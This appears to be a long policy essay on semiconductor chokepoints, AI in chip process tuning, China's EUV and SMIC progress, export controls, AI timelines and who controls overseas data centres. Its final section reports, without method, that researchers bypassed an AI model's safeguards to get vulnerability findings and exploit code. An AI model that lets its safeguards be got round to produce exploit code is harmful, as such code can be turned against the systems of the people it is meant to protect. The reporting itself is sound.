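A factory that has the machines still needs a recipe for each step, which specifies settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. Testing one recipe on a real wafer costs more than $1,000, according to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023). Engineers typically test about a hundred of the many trillions of possible combinations.

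The team, from the American equipment maker Lam Research, wanted to know whether algorithms could find a good recipe more cheaply than people. Real wafers vary too much for a fair comparison, so the team built a simulator of one step, etching a deep, narrow hole, and calibrated it with existing data. Players submitted recipes and saw the resulting holes. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch. A random recipe had a 0.003 per cent chance of meeting the target.

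The best of six process engineers had more than seven years of experience and met the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. Three algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of how settings affect results and uses it to choose the next experiment. Each made 100 attempts, first alone and then with a little of the best engineer's data and a range of settings that the engineer had chosen.

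| Algorithm | Attempts cheaper than the best engineer, working alone | The same, after a little of the engineer's data |
|---|---|---|
| First | under 1% | 20% |
| Second | 2% | 43% |
| Third | 11% | 42% |

Alone, the algorithms beat the engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. The team let one losing attempt continue, and it took $739,000 to reach the target. The algorithms did much better when they took over after the engineer had found roughly the right settings. The third algorithm then reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000, half of what the engineer spent alone. If the engineer kept control for longer, the cost rose again, because by then the algorithm chose better experiments than the engineer did.

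Halving the cost of a search doesn't necessarily halve the time it takes. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch, while the engineers averaged four. At the study's prices, $50,000 pays for 25 batches of one recipe or 10 batches of four, so a cheaper search can require more batches.

The study covered a single simulated step, and its algorithms started with no knowledge of chemistry or physics. Kanarik and colleagues suggested giving them some, for example by carrying over data from a similar process. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) applied this idea to real production wafers. Dicing cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. The algorithm was first run on plain silicon, and the results gave it a starting point for wafers 53 micrometres thick with layers of insulator and metal. It tested three recipes at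 a time, and experts still had to decide how much weight to give qualities such as the strength of the cut chips. This test was closer to factory conditions than a simulation, but cutting chips apart is much easier than making their transistors.

### Other ways to learn with fewer wafers

Engineers can replace some test wafers with simulations. When a machine prints very small shapes, the light distorts them, so engineers alter the mask to compensate. The software that makes these corrections needs a recipe, which takes many rounds of editing and testing to develop. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives this work to a language model agent, along with process manuals, a layout analysis program, and feedback from a commercial correction tool. The agent can try many recipes without using any wafers. But a simulator's accuracy depends on the measurements used to build it, and a factory starting a new process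 has few of them.

Measuring every wafer after every step would take too long, so factories check a sample. Virtual metrology estimates the other measurements from data the factory already has. For example, a model can predict the thickness of a layer on every wafer from the sensor readings of the machine that deposited it. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* goes further and proposes a system that detects slow drift in the process and adjusts the settings to correct it.

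When a batch fails, engineers have to find the faulty step among a thousand or more. Machine logs, recipes, measurements and defect images can total 300 to 800 gigabytes for one batch, and factories used to keep only samples or summaries. The hybrid system in the paper on sensor-rich industry combines machine learning with a language model to help engineers interpret this evidence. Diagnosis is a promising use of AI for a country short of equipment, since it needs no additional wafers and uses data the factory already produces.

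Tacit knowledge is harder to collect. ASML's engineers work beside its machines in customers' factories and learn some skills only from experience. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source. An AI system could record what experienced engineers do, ask them why, and answer novices' questions at any hour. That would help a factory that already has a few experts, but it would do little for one that has none unless the factory hired experts or stole their records.

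AI that is good at hacking could make such theft easier. Theft has happened without AI, and TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* recounts that ASML won a court judgment over stolen trade secrets. Stolen recipes rarely work unchanged on another factory's machines, which used to limit their value. But Kanarik and colleagues expect algorithms to do well when a process only needs retuning, for instance for a different machine. A thief with roughly the right settings could let an algorithm finish the tuning, much as the Lam engineer did.

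### Where China stands in late 2026

China's most advanced chips come from SMIC, its largest foundry. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes with its N+3 process. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to this teardown, N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, which is several generations old. A second teardown, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, found N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

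SMIC gets this far without EUV by multiple patterning. A DUV machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart, and further rounds of depositing and etching material turn each line into four, 32 nanometres apart. Each added step can ruin chips. The resulting processor is also inefficient. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, or more than five times as much work per watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this to Huawei's core designs as well as SMIC's process. For AI data centres, low efficiency means larger electricity bills and more chips for the same work.

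Huawei's answer is to stack layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding. Its Kirin 9050 is the first chip to use the method, and Huawei claims that transistor density rose by 53.5 per cent, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Ma reports in *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026) that Huawei has also brought forward its next Ascend AI accelerator, the 960DT, by nine months to early 2027.

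China is closer in memory. Some of the phones that Ahmad and Wagner opened contained chips from the Chinese company CXMT that were about one generation behind the Samsung chips in other phones. CXMT announced mass production of a newer generation in September. But these chips are phone memory, and HBM also requires connecting many such chips vertically.

Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography and much stronger in etching and deposition, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun producing immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports that the company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James puts ASML's output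 at 130 machines. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase cautioned that making a few machines is different from making ones that stay precise and reliable over thousands of wafer runs. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the flagship Chinese DUV machine contains Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

Even so, SMIC's sales are growing fast. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 per cent coming from China, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026). SMIC's co-chief executive said the industry expects a severe capacity shortage from 2027 until at least mid-2028.

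### The EUV prototype and who built it

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year (summarised in TrendForce, 2025). The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The report relies on unnamed sources and was still unconfirmed in May 2026.

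A prototype that made working chips would still not be a commercial machine. Perfecting EUV took ASML nearly two decades, and at the same pace from its prototype, China would have a commercial machine in the early 2040s. China should be faster, because its engineers know that the method works and have had older ASML parts to study. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who is now an analyst, says the only question is the timetable, as quoted by Choi (최) in *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV...'中 맨해튼 프로젝트' 재조명*. Korean specialists are far more doubtful. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that they doubt China can develop a viable machine within ten years, and suspect that laboratories publicise prototypes partly to attract funding and to make export controls look futile.

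Two Chinese start-ups have since shown EUV light sources. Langdao Silex's produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, compared with about 250 for ASML's machines when they entered mass production. The company claims that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial product in three to five years. EUVIC Optics uses solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide ones, and mirrors assembled from many small pieces. It raised about $7 million in November, the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports in *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу*. Its founder says the prototype can already help inspect chips for defects and develop photoresists. These are sensible uses for a weak source, and they would give Chinese suppliers practice with EUV light before they have a lithography machine.

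Money and hired engineers explain most of this progress. Former ASML engineers led the work in Shenzhen, reverse-engineering the company's machines, and Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes. China offered foreign specialists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, joined the effort, and his team filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. Choi attributes the progress to people, subsidies and the example of ASML's existing machines, and doesn't mention AI.

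Ahmad and Wagner likewise attribute SMIC's gains to heavy use of multiple patterning and to adjusting chip designs and the manufacturing process to suit each other. SMIC may well use AI to inspect wafers or tune recipes, as other chipmakers do, but no public measurement separates the effect of AI from the effects of experienced staff and years of production. The 2025 and 2026 studies of AI in process development show what the methods can do in a single manufacturing step, and these studies came too late to help with a prototype finished in early 2025.

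### Replacing the materials that China controls

The countries that deny China chipmaking machines are themselves looking for substitutes for rare earths, gallium and germanium. The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, a rare earth, and often a little dysprosium, which keeps them working at high temperatures. These magnets are used in electric car motors and in the parts of lithography machines that move the wafer. Gallium is used in radar chips and fast chargers, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibres.

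AI is good at proposing new materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Researchers in Berkeley reported the same year that their automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the Berkeley data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. A crystal that is predicted to be stable may also make a weak magnet or be impossible to produce by the tonne.

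A British start-up, Materials Nexus, has gone further with one candidate. In 2024 it announced MagNex, a magnet without rare earths, and said its AI had found the material in only three months. The company worked with British research institutes to make and test it. A car manufacturer would also need, among other things, proof that the magnet keeps its strength for years in a hot motor and a factory that can make millions of identical ones, so the faster search removes only the first part of the delay.

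Substitutes for gallium and germanium are harder to invent, because the useful properties of gallium nitride, for example, depend on gallium itself. Users can sometimes switch to another known material, such as silicon carbide in power electronics, but it does not suit every use. Aluminium refineries outside China could recover gallium, so a new source is often easier to find than a new material. AI could help the refineries' operators tune the chemistry. China's lead in rare earths also comes largely from processing. Neighbouring rare earths are so chemically alike that separating them takes hundreds of stages, and Chinese refiners have spent decades learning to run those stages cheaply.

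### Cheap know-how and slow experiments

One argument that AI could break these chokepoints is that a recipe is only information. Much of what an experienced engineer knows is also written down in textbooks, patents, machine manuals and old test results, which a language model can read. The Lam algorithms failed on their own because they lacked this knowledge. A system that combined it with good statistical search might not need the expert's early guidance or most of the experiments.

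But wafers still take just as long to process. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory needs 20 rounds of improvement to reach a good yield, and that in each round a wafer spends 10 weeks in the factory and engineers spend 2 weeks working out what to change.

| | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 12 | 240 |
| AI analyses results instantly | 20 | 10 | 200 |
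| AI halves the number of rounds | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| AI does both | 10 | 10 | 100 |

AI would save little time just by thinking faster, and much more by choosing better experiments. The halved cost in the Lam result suggests that such gains are possible for a single step, but whether they carry over to a thousand interacting steps is unknown. If AI cut the number of rounds to three, the factory would still need 30 weeks, and a mistake in the third round would add another ten.

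Money can also shorten the wait, because a well-funded factory can run many experiments at once. This favours China in its DUV factories, which have plenty of customers and state support. It helps much less with EUV, where China has at most one reported machine to experiment on.

Established chipmakers can use the same AI and have more data to give it. Kanarik and colleagues expect the shortage of measurements near the target, which they call the "little data" problem, to persist even with better algorithms. TSMC has far more of these measurements than SMIC because it has run EUV machines in mass production for years. AI could therefore widen the gap at the leading edge while making older processes easier to copy. An older process can still be valuable to a buyer facing an export ban, because a domestic supply of mediocre accelerators reduces the harm from a cutoff.

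Very capable AI might also speed up physical work, either by having robots run experiments around the clock or by making simulators good enough to replace most of the wafers used in experiments. Simulation is more promising for chips, because leading factories already run day and night with little manual labour. But engineers calibrate simulators on real measurements, and a country without an EUV machine would have to get these from its prototype or steal them.

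## Whether replacements can be built before AI shifts the balance

A chokepoint gives its holder leverage only while the buyer has no replacement. Building a replacement takes years of physical work that engineers cannot skip, such as putting up a factory, installing its machines and waiting for test wafers. If a country finishes that work before AI becomes transformative, the holder loses its leverage just before it would have been most valuable. If AI arrives first, the holder controls an input in far greater demand until the replacement is finished.

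### How long the building takes

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there around the end of 2024, more than four years later. In Taiwan, where suppliers and experienced staff are close by, it needs two or three years to do the same. In both places, TSMC already knew the process and could buy every machine it needed.

Ordinary factories can be built faster than chip factories. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China at best, 10 to 12 months more typically, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months. Chip factories take longer because they need extremely clean rooms and engineers have to tune a thousand or more steps before enough of the chips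 work.

The same report describes how the United States replaced natural rubber after Japan's conquests in the Second World War cut off most of its supply. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and the government paid for the plants. Output grew more than fourfold a year, but building the industry from almost nothing still took four years.

Even countries that are free to buy chipmaking equipment have to wait for it. ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year to supply all the world's leading-edge factories, and SMIC's management expects chip capacity to stay short until at least mid-2028. The chips also need electricity, and a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

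### What a tenfold speed-up saves

Suppose a replacement for a denied machine takes ten years, made up of six years of engineering and four years of construction and qualification (proving that the machine or factory works reliably enough for customers). AI then makes the engineering ten times as fast. The total is:

6 ÷ 10 + 4 = 4.6 years

If engineering, which is more than half the work, went ten times faster, the whole project would be only about twice as fast. Even if engineering took no time, the rest of the project would take four years. A tenfold speed-up is also optimistic, because much of the engineering on a chip process consists of waiting for wafers.

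The calculation assumes that AI is available from the project's first day. But a project may already be under way when transformative AI arrives, in which case AI can speed up only the remaining engineering. In the table, the project starts at the beginning of 2027 and AI arrives at the beginning of the year shown.

| Transformative AI arrives | Replacement ready | Years the holder keeps control after AI arrives |
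|---|---|---|
| 2027 | mid-2031 | 4.6 |
| 2030 | early 2034 | 4.3 |
| 2033 | 2037 | 4 |
| 2035 | 2037 | 2 |
| 2037 or later | 2037 | 0 |

If AI arrives before 2033, the holder keeps control for four to five years after its arrival. Beyond 2033, each year of delay in AI shortens that period by a full year. Six years of engineering done in advance save the rival only about seven months once AI can do the same work, whereas a year of construction done in advance saves a full year. A country that expects transformative AI soon therefore gains most from work that AI cannot speed up, such as constructing buildings, connecting power and training technicians, though it risks building for a design that fails.

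### Robots that build factories

AI could also speed up construction if it controlled machines that do physical work. Damon Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving, a funder of research on AI risk, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI would gain this control soon after it could do everything people do at a computer. He notes that people have operated machines by remote control since the 1940s, so building mechanical hands has been less of an obstacle than controlling them well. A $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

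Binder estimated growth from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He combined these with data on the equipment each industry uses, and in his model he replaced the workers with robots and computing power. He calculated that the economy could double roughly every year if it reinvested everything it made, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

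*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds that output would double in just over two years even if robots and computing power were ten times as expensive and machines ran only as many hours as today. The result agrees with earlier estimates that also assume full automation, including one that Davidson and Hadshar made for Forethought in 2025. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, which lets producers change their methods to suit robots, finds a doubling time of four to eight months.

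Economists usually expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, and most of the disagreement with them comes from the assumption of full automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move over from the other 19, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That works for tasks that most people can learn, but freed office workers could not quickly learn to make Zeiss's EUV mirrors.

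The boom would also start slowly. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal to switch at once. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double, while electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. In the table, the holder keeps its chokepoint for roughly four years, so the first doubling of the power supply would take up most of that period.

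Slow delivery of robots would delay the replacement in the ten-year example. If robots doubled the pace of construction from the day AI arrived, the replacement would take 2.6 years. If they became available only three years later, builders would already have spent 2.4 years working at the normal speed, and the replacement would take 3.8 years.

Three years is a reasonable guess for a first wave of robots. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible, if demand explodes at the end of 2027. The world made about 16,000 in 2025. Building factories would take up much of 2028. The scarcest component is the precision gearing in the robots' joints, and its current output would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. These estimates assume human engineers and mostly leave out robots that build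 more robots, so they describe the years before Binder's growth begins and do not refute it.

Commenters on Part 1 disputed whether chips would limit growth, and one expected leading-edge chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling output every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs and that a larger chip industry can compensate for long lead times, but conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the tables' broad sectors. Chips' small share of that equipment is only weak evidence against a bottleneck, since a gallium shortage can stop a factory even though gallium costs almost nothing. Robots could probably run on older chips, which are easier to make, but the most efficient AI data centres could not.

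Even a very fast expansion takes time to produce many machines. A rival that made five EUV machines in its first year and doubled its output every year would need almost four years to match ASML's current 70 a year, and ASML would be expanding too.

### Why the date matters for export controls

Arguments about whether the United States should sell advanced chips to China often depend on when transformative AI will arrive. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an early 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, sets out the disagreement. If AI becomes transformative within two or three years, a ban leaves China with too few chips to run advanced AI on a large scale, even if it builds or copies the models. If that takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own chip industry, and the ban will have cost American companies revenue and sped up their replacement.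 The chip analyst Dylan Patel expected the restrictions to help China win in the long run unless AI "does something in the short-term".

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defends looser chip controls on the basis of a long timeline to superintelligence. It argues that progress from larger training runs seems to have "hit a wall" and that leading models have become hard to tell apart. In that case, controls would mostly shut American firms out of the largest chip market. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman had called for tighter controls on every layer of the chip supply chain if superintelligence is achievable.

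The Brookings article appeared in February 2026, two months before AISI recorded a jump in hacking ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That jump makes it hard to argue that AI progress has plateaued in general. The conditional argument still stands, because AI can keep progressing for many years without transforming the economy.

A short timeline does not automatically favour controls either. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes planners who believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the work people do, will dominate for a century. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. But it argued that China could gather enough of them in one place to match the largest American training runs, which then used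 about 100,000 chips, and probably the next few sizes up. China's patched-together supplies would fall short only when a single model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030.

If CSIS is right, a ban would do little to stop China from training a transformative model in 2027. It would still limit how many copies China could run, since a third of the chips would support about a third as many AI workers. The controls would affect training most if transformative AI arrived in the early or mid-2030s, after training runs had outgrown China's chip supply but before Chinese factories had caught up.

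Different bans also take different times to work. A developer needs roughly 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips and another 6 to 18 to build a model with them, so a ban on finished chips affects the rival's models after one or two years. A ban on chipmaking machines takes longer, because it affects models only after the factories that would have used the machines fall behind. China has been unable to buy ASML's EUV machines since 2019, and the effect on SMIC was plain by about 2023. If new equipment restrictions took as long to work, those imposed in 2026 would start to reduce China's chip output around 2030 and affect its models a year or two later.

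This explains why the technology analyst Ben Thompson, as ICLE reports, wanted to drop the bans on finished chips and tighten those on chipmaking machines. His policy would give up an advantage in the next few years to keep one in the 2030s, which would be a poor choice if transformative AI arrived in 2028.

### How soon transformative AI might arrive

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive span more than two decades. In January 2025 Amodei suggested that extremely powerful AI could emerge by 2026 or 2027. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, added a few years to AI executives' dates because of their incentives, and arrived at 2030 or slightly later. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI 2027 project had a median forecast of 2029 for AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and his colleague Eli Lifland's median was in the early 2030s. In August 2026, Binder thought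 current systems were not close to doing all the work that people can do, and said nobody knows whether AI will reach that point in 2030 or 2050.

These forecasts describe different events. AI that programs better than any person could make chip design and research much faster without speeding up construction. Binder's robots need AI that can handle almost everything. The holder of a chip chokepoint might therefore see demand for its product rise sharply several years before anyone can build a replacement faster than today.

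The gap between Amodei's and Lambert's forecasts matters little for the ten-year replacement in the table, because the holder would keep control for more than four years after AI arrives, whether that happens in 2027 or 2030. If AI arrives in 2050, the holder would have no control left. Whether the chokepoint matters therefore depends on whether AI arrives before or after the mid-2030s, and experts disagree about that.

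How long replacement will take is just as uncertain. Estimates of when China will have a usable EUV machine range from 2028 to the later 2030s or beyond. If the optimists are right about China's EUV and the sceptics are right about AI, China will have the machine long before AI shifts the balance.

### Whether China would seek independence anyway

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that China's drive to make its own chips came before American controls. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency part of its industrial plans in 2015, while American chip controls began to take shape only after 2019. The paper is responding to the case for selling chips to China, which rests on the assumption that sales weaken this drive.

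The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they may have accelerated it. Chinese chip designers who could order from TSMC had little reason to use SMIC's worse process until they lost that access.

Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, makes a stronger version of the reply in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026). China buys American chips while building its own, and a temporary relaxation of controls does not change its plans because it knows Washington could cut off supply at any time. Beijing has told data centre operators to buy over half of their chips from Chinese producers. Bresnick therefore sees controls as a delaying tactic. They do little to speed up a programme that would exist anyway, and they hurt China now, because Huawei's reported output of 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year amounts to less than 1 per cent of the computing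 capacity that its American competitors produce.

### The H200 experiment

Over the following months, the United States tested the argument for selling chips to China. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 accelerator to approved Chinese customers. The Biden administration had tightened export controls in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for access to chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

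Under a January 2026 rule, US officials reviewed applications to export H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory had to test them, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

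Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first shipments to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences came in August. Most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

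Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That is about an eighth of the accelerators CSIS had projected for China at the end of 2025, and an H200 is faster than most of those. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation products, which include the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter, but did not disclose how much of that came from the H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Nvidia gave no reason for stopping.

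Beijing's refusal supports Bresnick and the FDD, who reject the idea that access to American chips keeps China dependent. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the earlier controls, because by 2025 Beijing had already been losing supplies for three years. The refusal also meant that Chinese companies, which were short of computing power, went without chips they could have used immediately. That makes sense for a government that expects the contest to last a decade, but much less sense if transformative AI is two years away.

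Chinese companies could wait partly because they could rent American chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. On 16 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this. BIS also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), required licences for shipments to those four countries and Brazil.

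Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H200s, less than 1 per cent of the number in the 100,000-chip clusters that CSIS described. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says companies have 90 days to sort out existing arrangements.

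It is unclear whether the rule will last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to a split between government departments over issuing it. It also notes that BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, and had asked Congress for a law that would. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not reduce total revenue because customers elsewhere were waiting for chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If so, Nvidia loses little by turning Chinese customers away, at least while the shortage lasts.

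*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, April 2026) argued that Washington's changes of direction made it hard for allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. Washington tightened its rules in January 2025, loosened them later that year and tightened them again in November 2026. A ban on chips or rented computing power takes a year or two to affect a rival's models, so a government that reverses its policy every year may also suffer the diplomatic damage from each ban without delaying its rival much.

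## Who can cut off data centres and models in other countries

Three parties usually have some control over a data centre abroad. The host state controls the land, the electricity and the police. Another state, nearly always the United States, makes the law that governs the chips and often the company running them. Washington's November rule on rented computing power, for example, covers data centres in Malaysia because the chips inside them are subject to American law. The owner of an AI model running in the data centre, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, decides who may use it there.

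| Party | What it can stop | How fast | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Electricity, water, data cables and permits, and it can seize the building | Hours | Move work to other countries, refuse to supply more chips |
| State whose law covers the chips and the operator | New chips, spare parts and the operator's services | Hours for services, one or two years before a chip ban affects models | Keep running the installed chips, or seize them |
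| Owner of the model | Use of its models | Hours | Switch to another company's model or an open-weight one |

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal control of an AI system from the practical ability to run it, which depends on power, cooling and fibre. Cruzes says training is hard to move because thousands of chips have to work in step, while inference, or running a trained model, is easier to move. A host country that cuts the power therefore does more harm to a company training a model there than to one running a model for customers, provided the second company has spare capacity elsewhere.

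A host country that seized a data centre's chips would not get a usable closed model if the owner had encrypted or deleted the copy stored there. It would also lose its supply of newer chips. But it could still run open-weight models on the seized chips, so seizure becomes more attractive as those models improve.

### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries. The German economist Clemens Fuest puts Europe's share below 5 per cent, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

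China's share is the least certain. A Federal Reserve (2026) analysis treats data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because little about them is public. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia accelerator from 2022). Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI's May 2025 estimate of 15 per cent for China came from a count of large clusters, so the lower share in the newer estimate doesn't necessarily mean China has lost ground.

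*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many customers rent computing power remotely. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad, so the US government can give orders to the owners of more than the 72 per cent of computing power located in the United States.

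Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe the main national projects as they stood in the middle of 2026.

| Place | Main project | Planned size | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Campus under a framework agreement with the United States | 5 gigawatts | American chips, on American conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a state-backed company | 2.2 gigawatts | American technology |
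| European Union | Four or five "gigafactories" | About 100,000 accelerators each | Imported accelerators |
| India | Models for Indian languages, and a supercomputer financed by the UAE | – | Foreign capital and chips |
| Japan | Domestic models and computing power as a fallback | – | Global supply chains |

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 130 to 180 megawatts, so the UAE campus could power roughly 3 to 4 million if the partners build all of it. That would cost about $200 billion at the $40 billion per gigawatt that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Five European gigafactories would together hold 500,000 accelerators, fewer than the 550,000 already at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's projects also fall short of its ambitions. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

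The Gulf states can offer energy and money for data centres, but Washington controls their access to the chips. The UAE accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a think tank index in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. It concludes that a country building its own data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly swaps dependence on their services for dependence on American hardware.

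### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

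The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department can use such an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

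The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that it gave Fable the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that a senior official told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. In later tests, every model it tried, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though it says government researchers who tested its safeguards also found them extraordinarily strong. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to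 Mythos.

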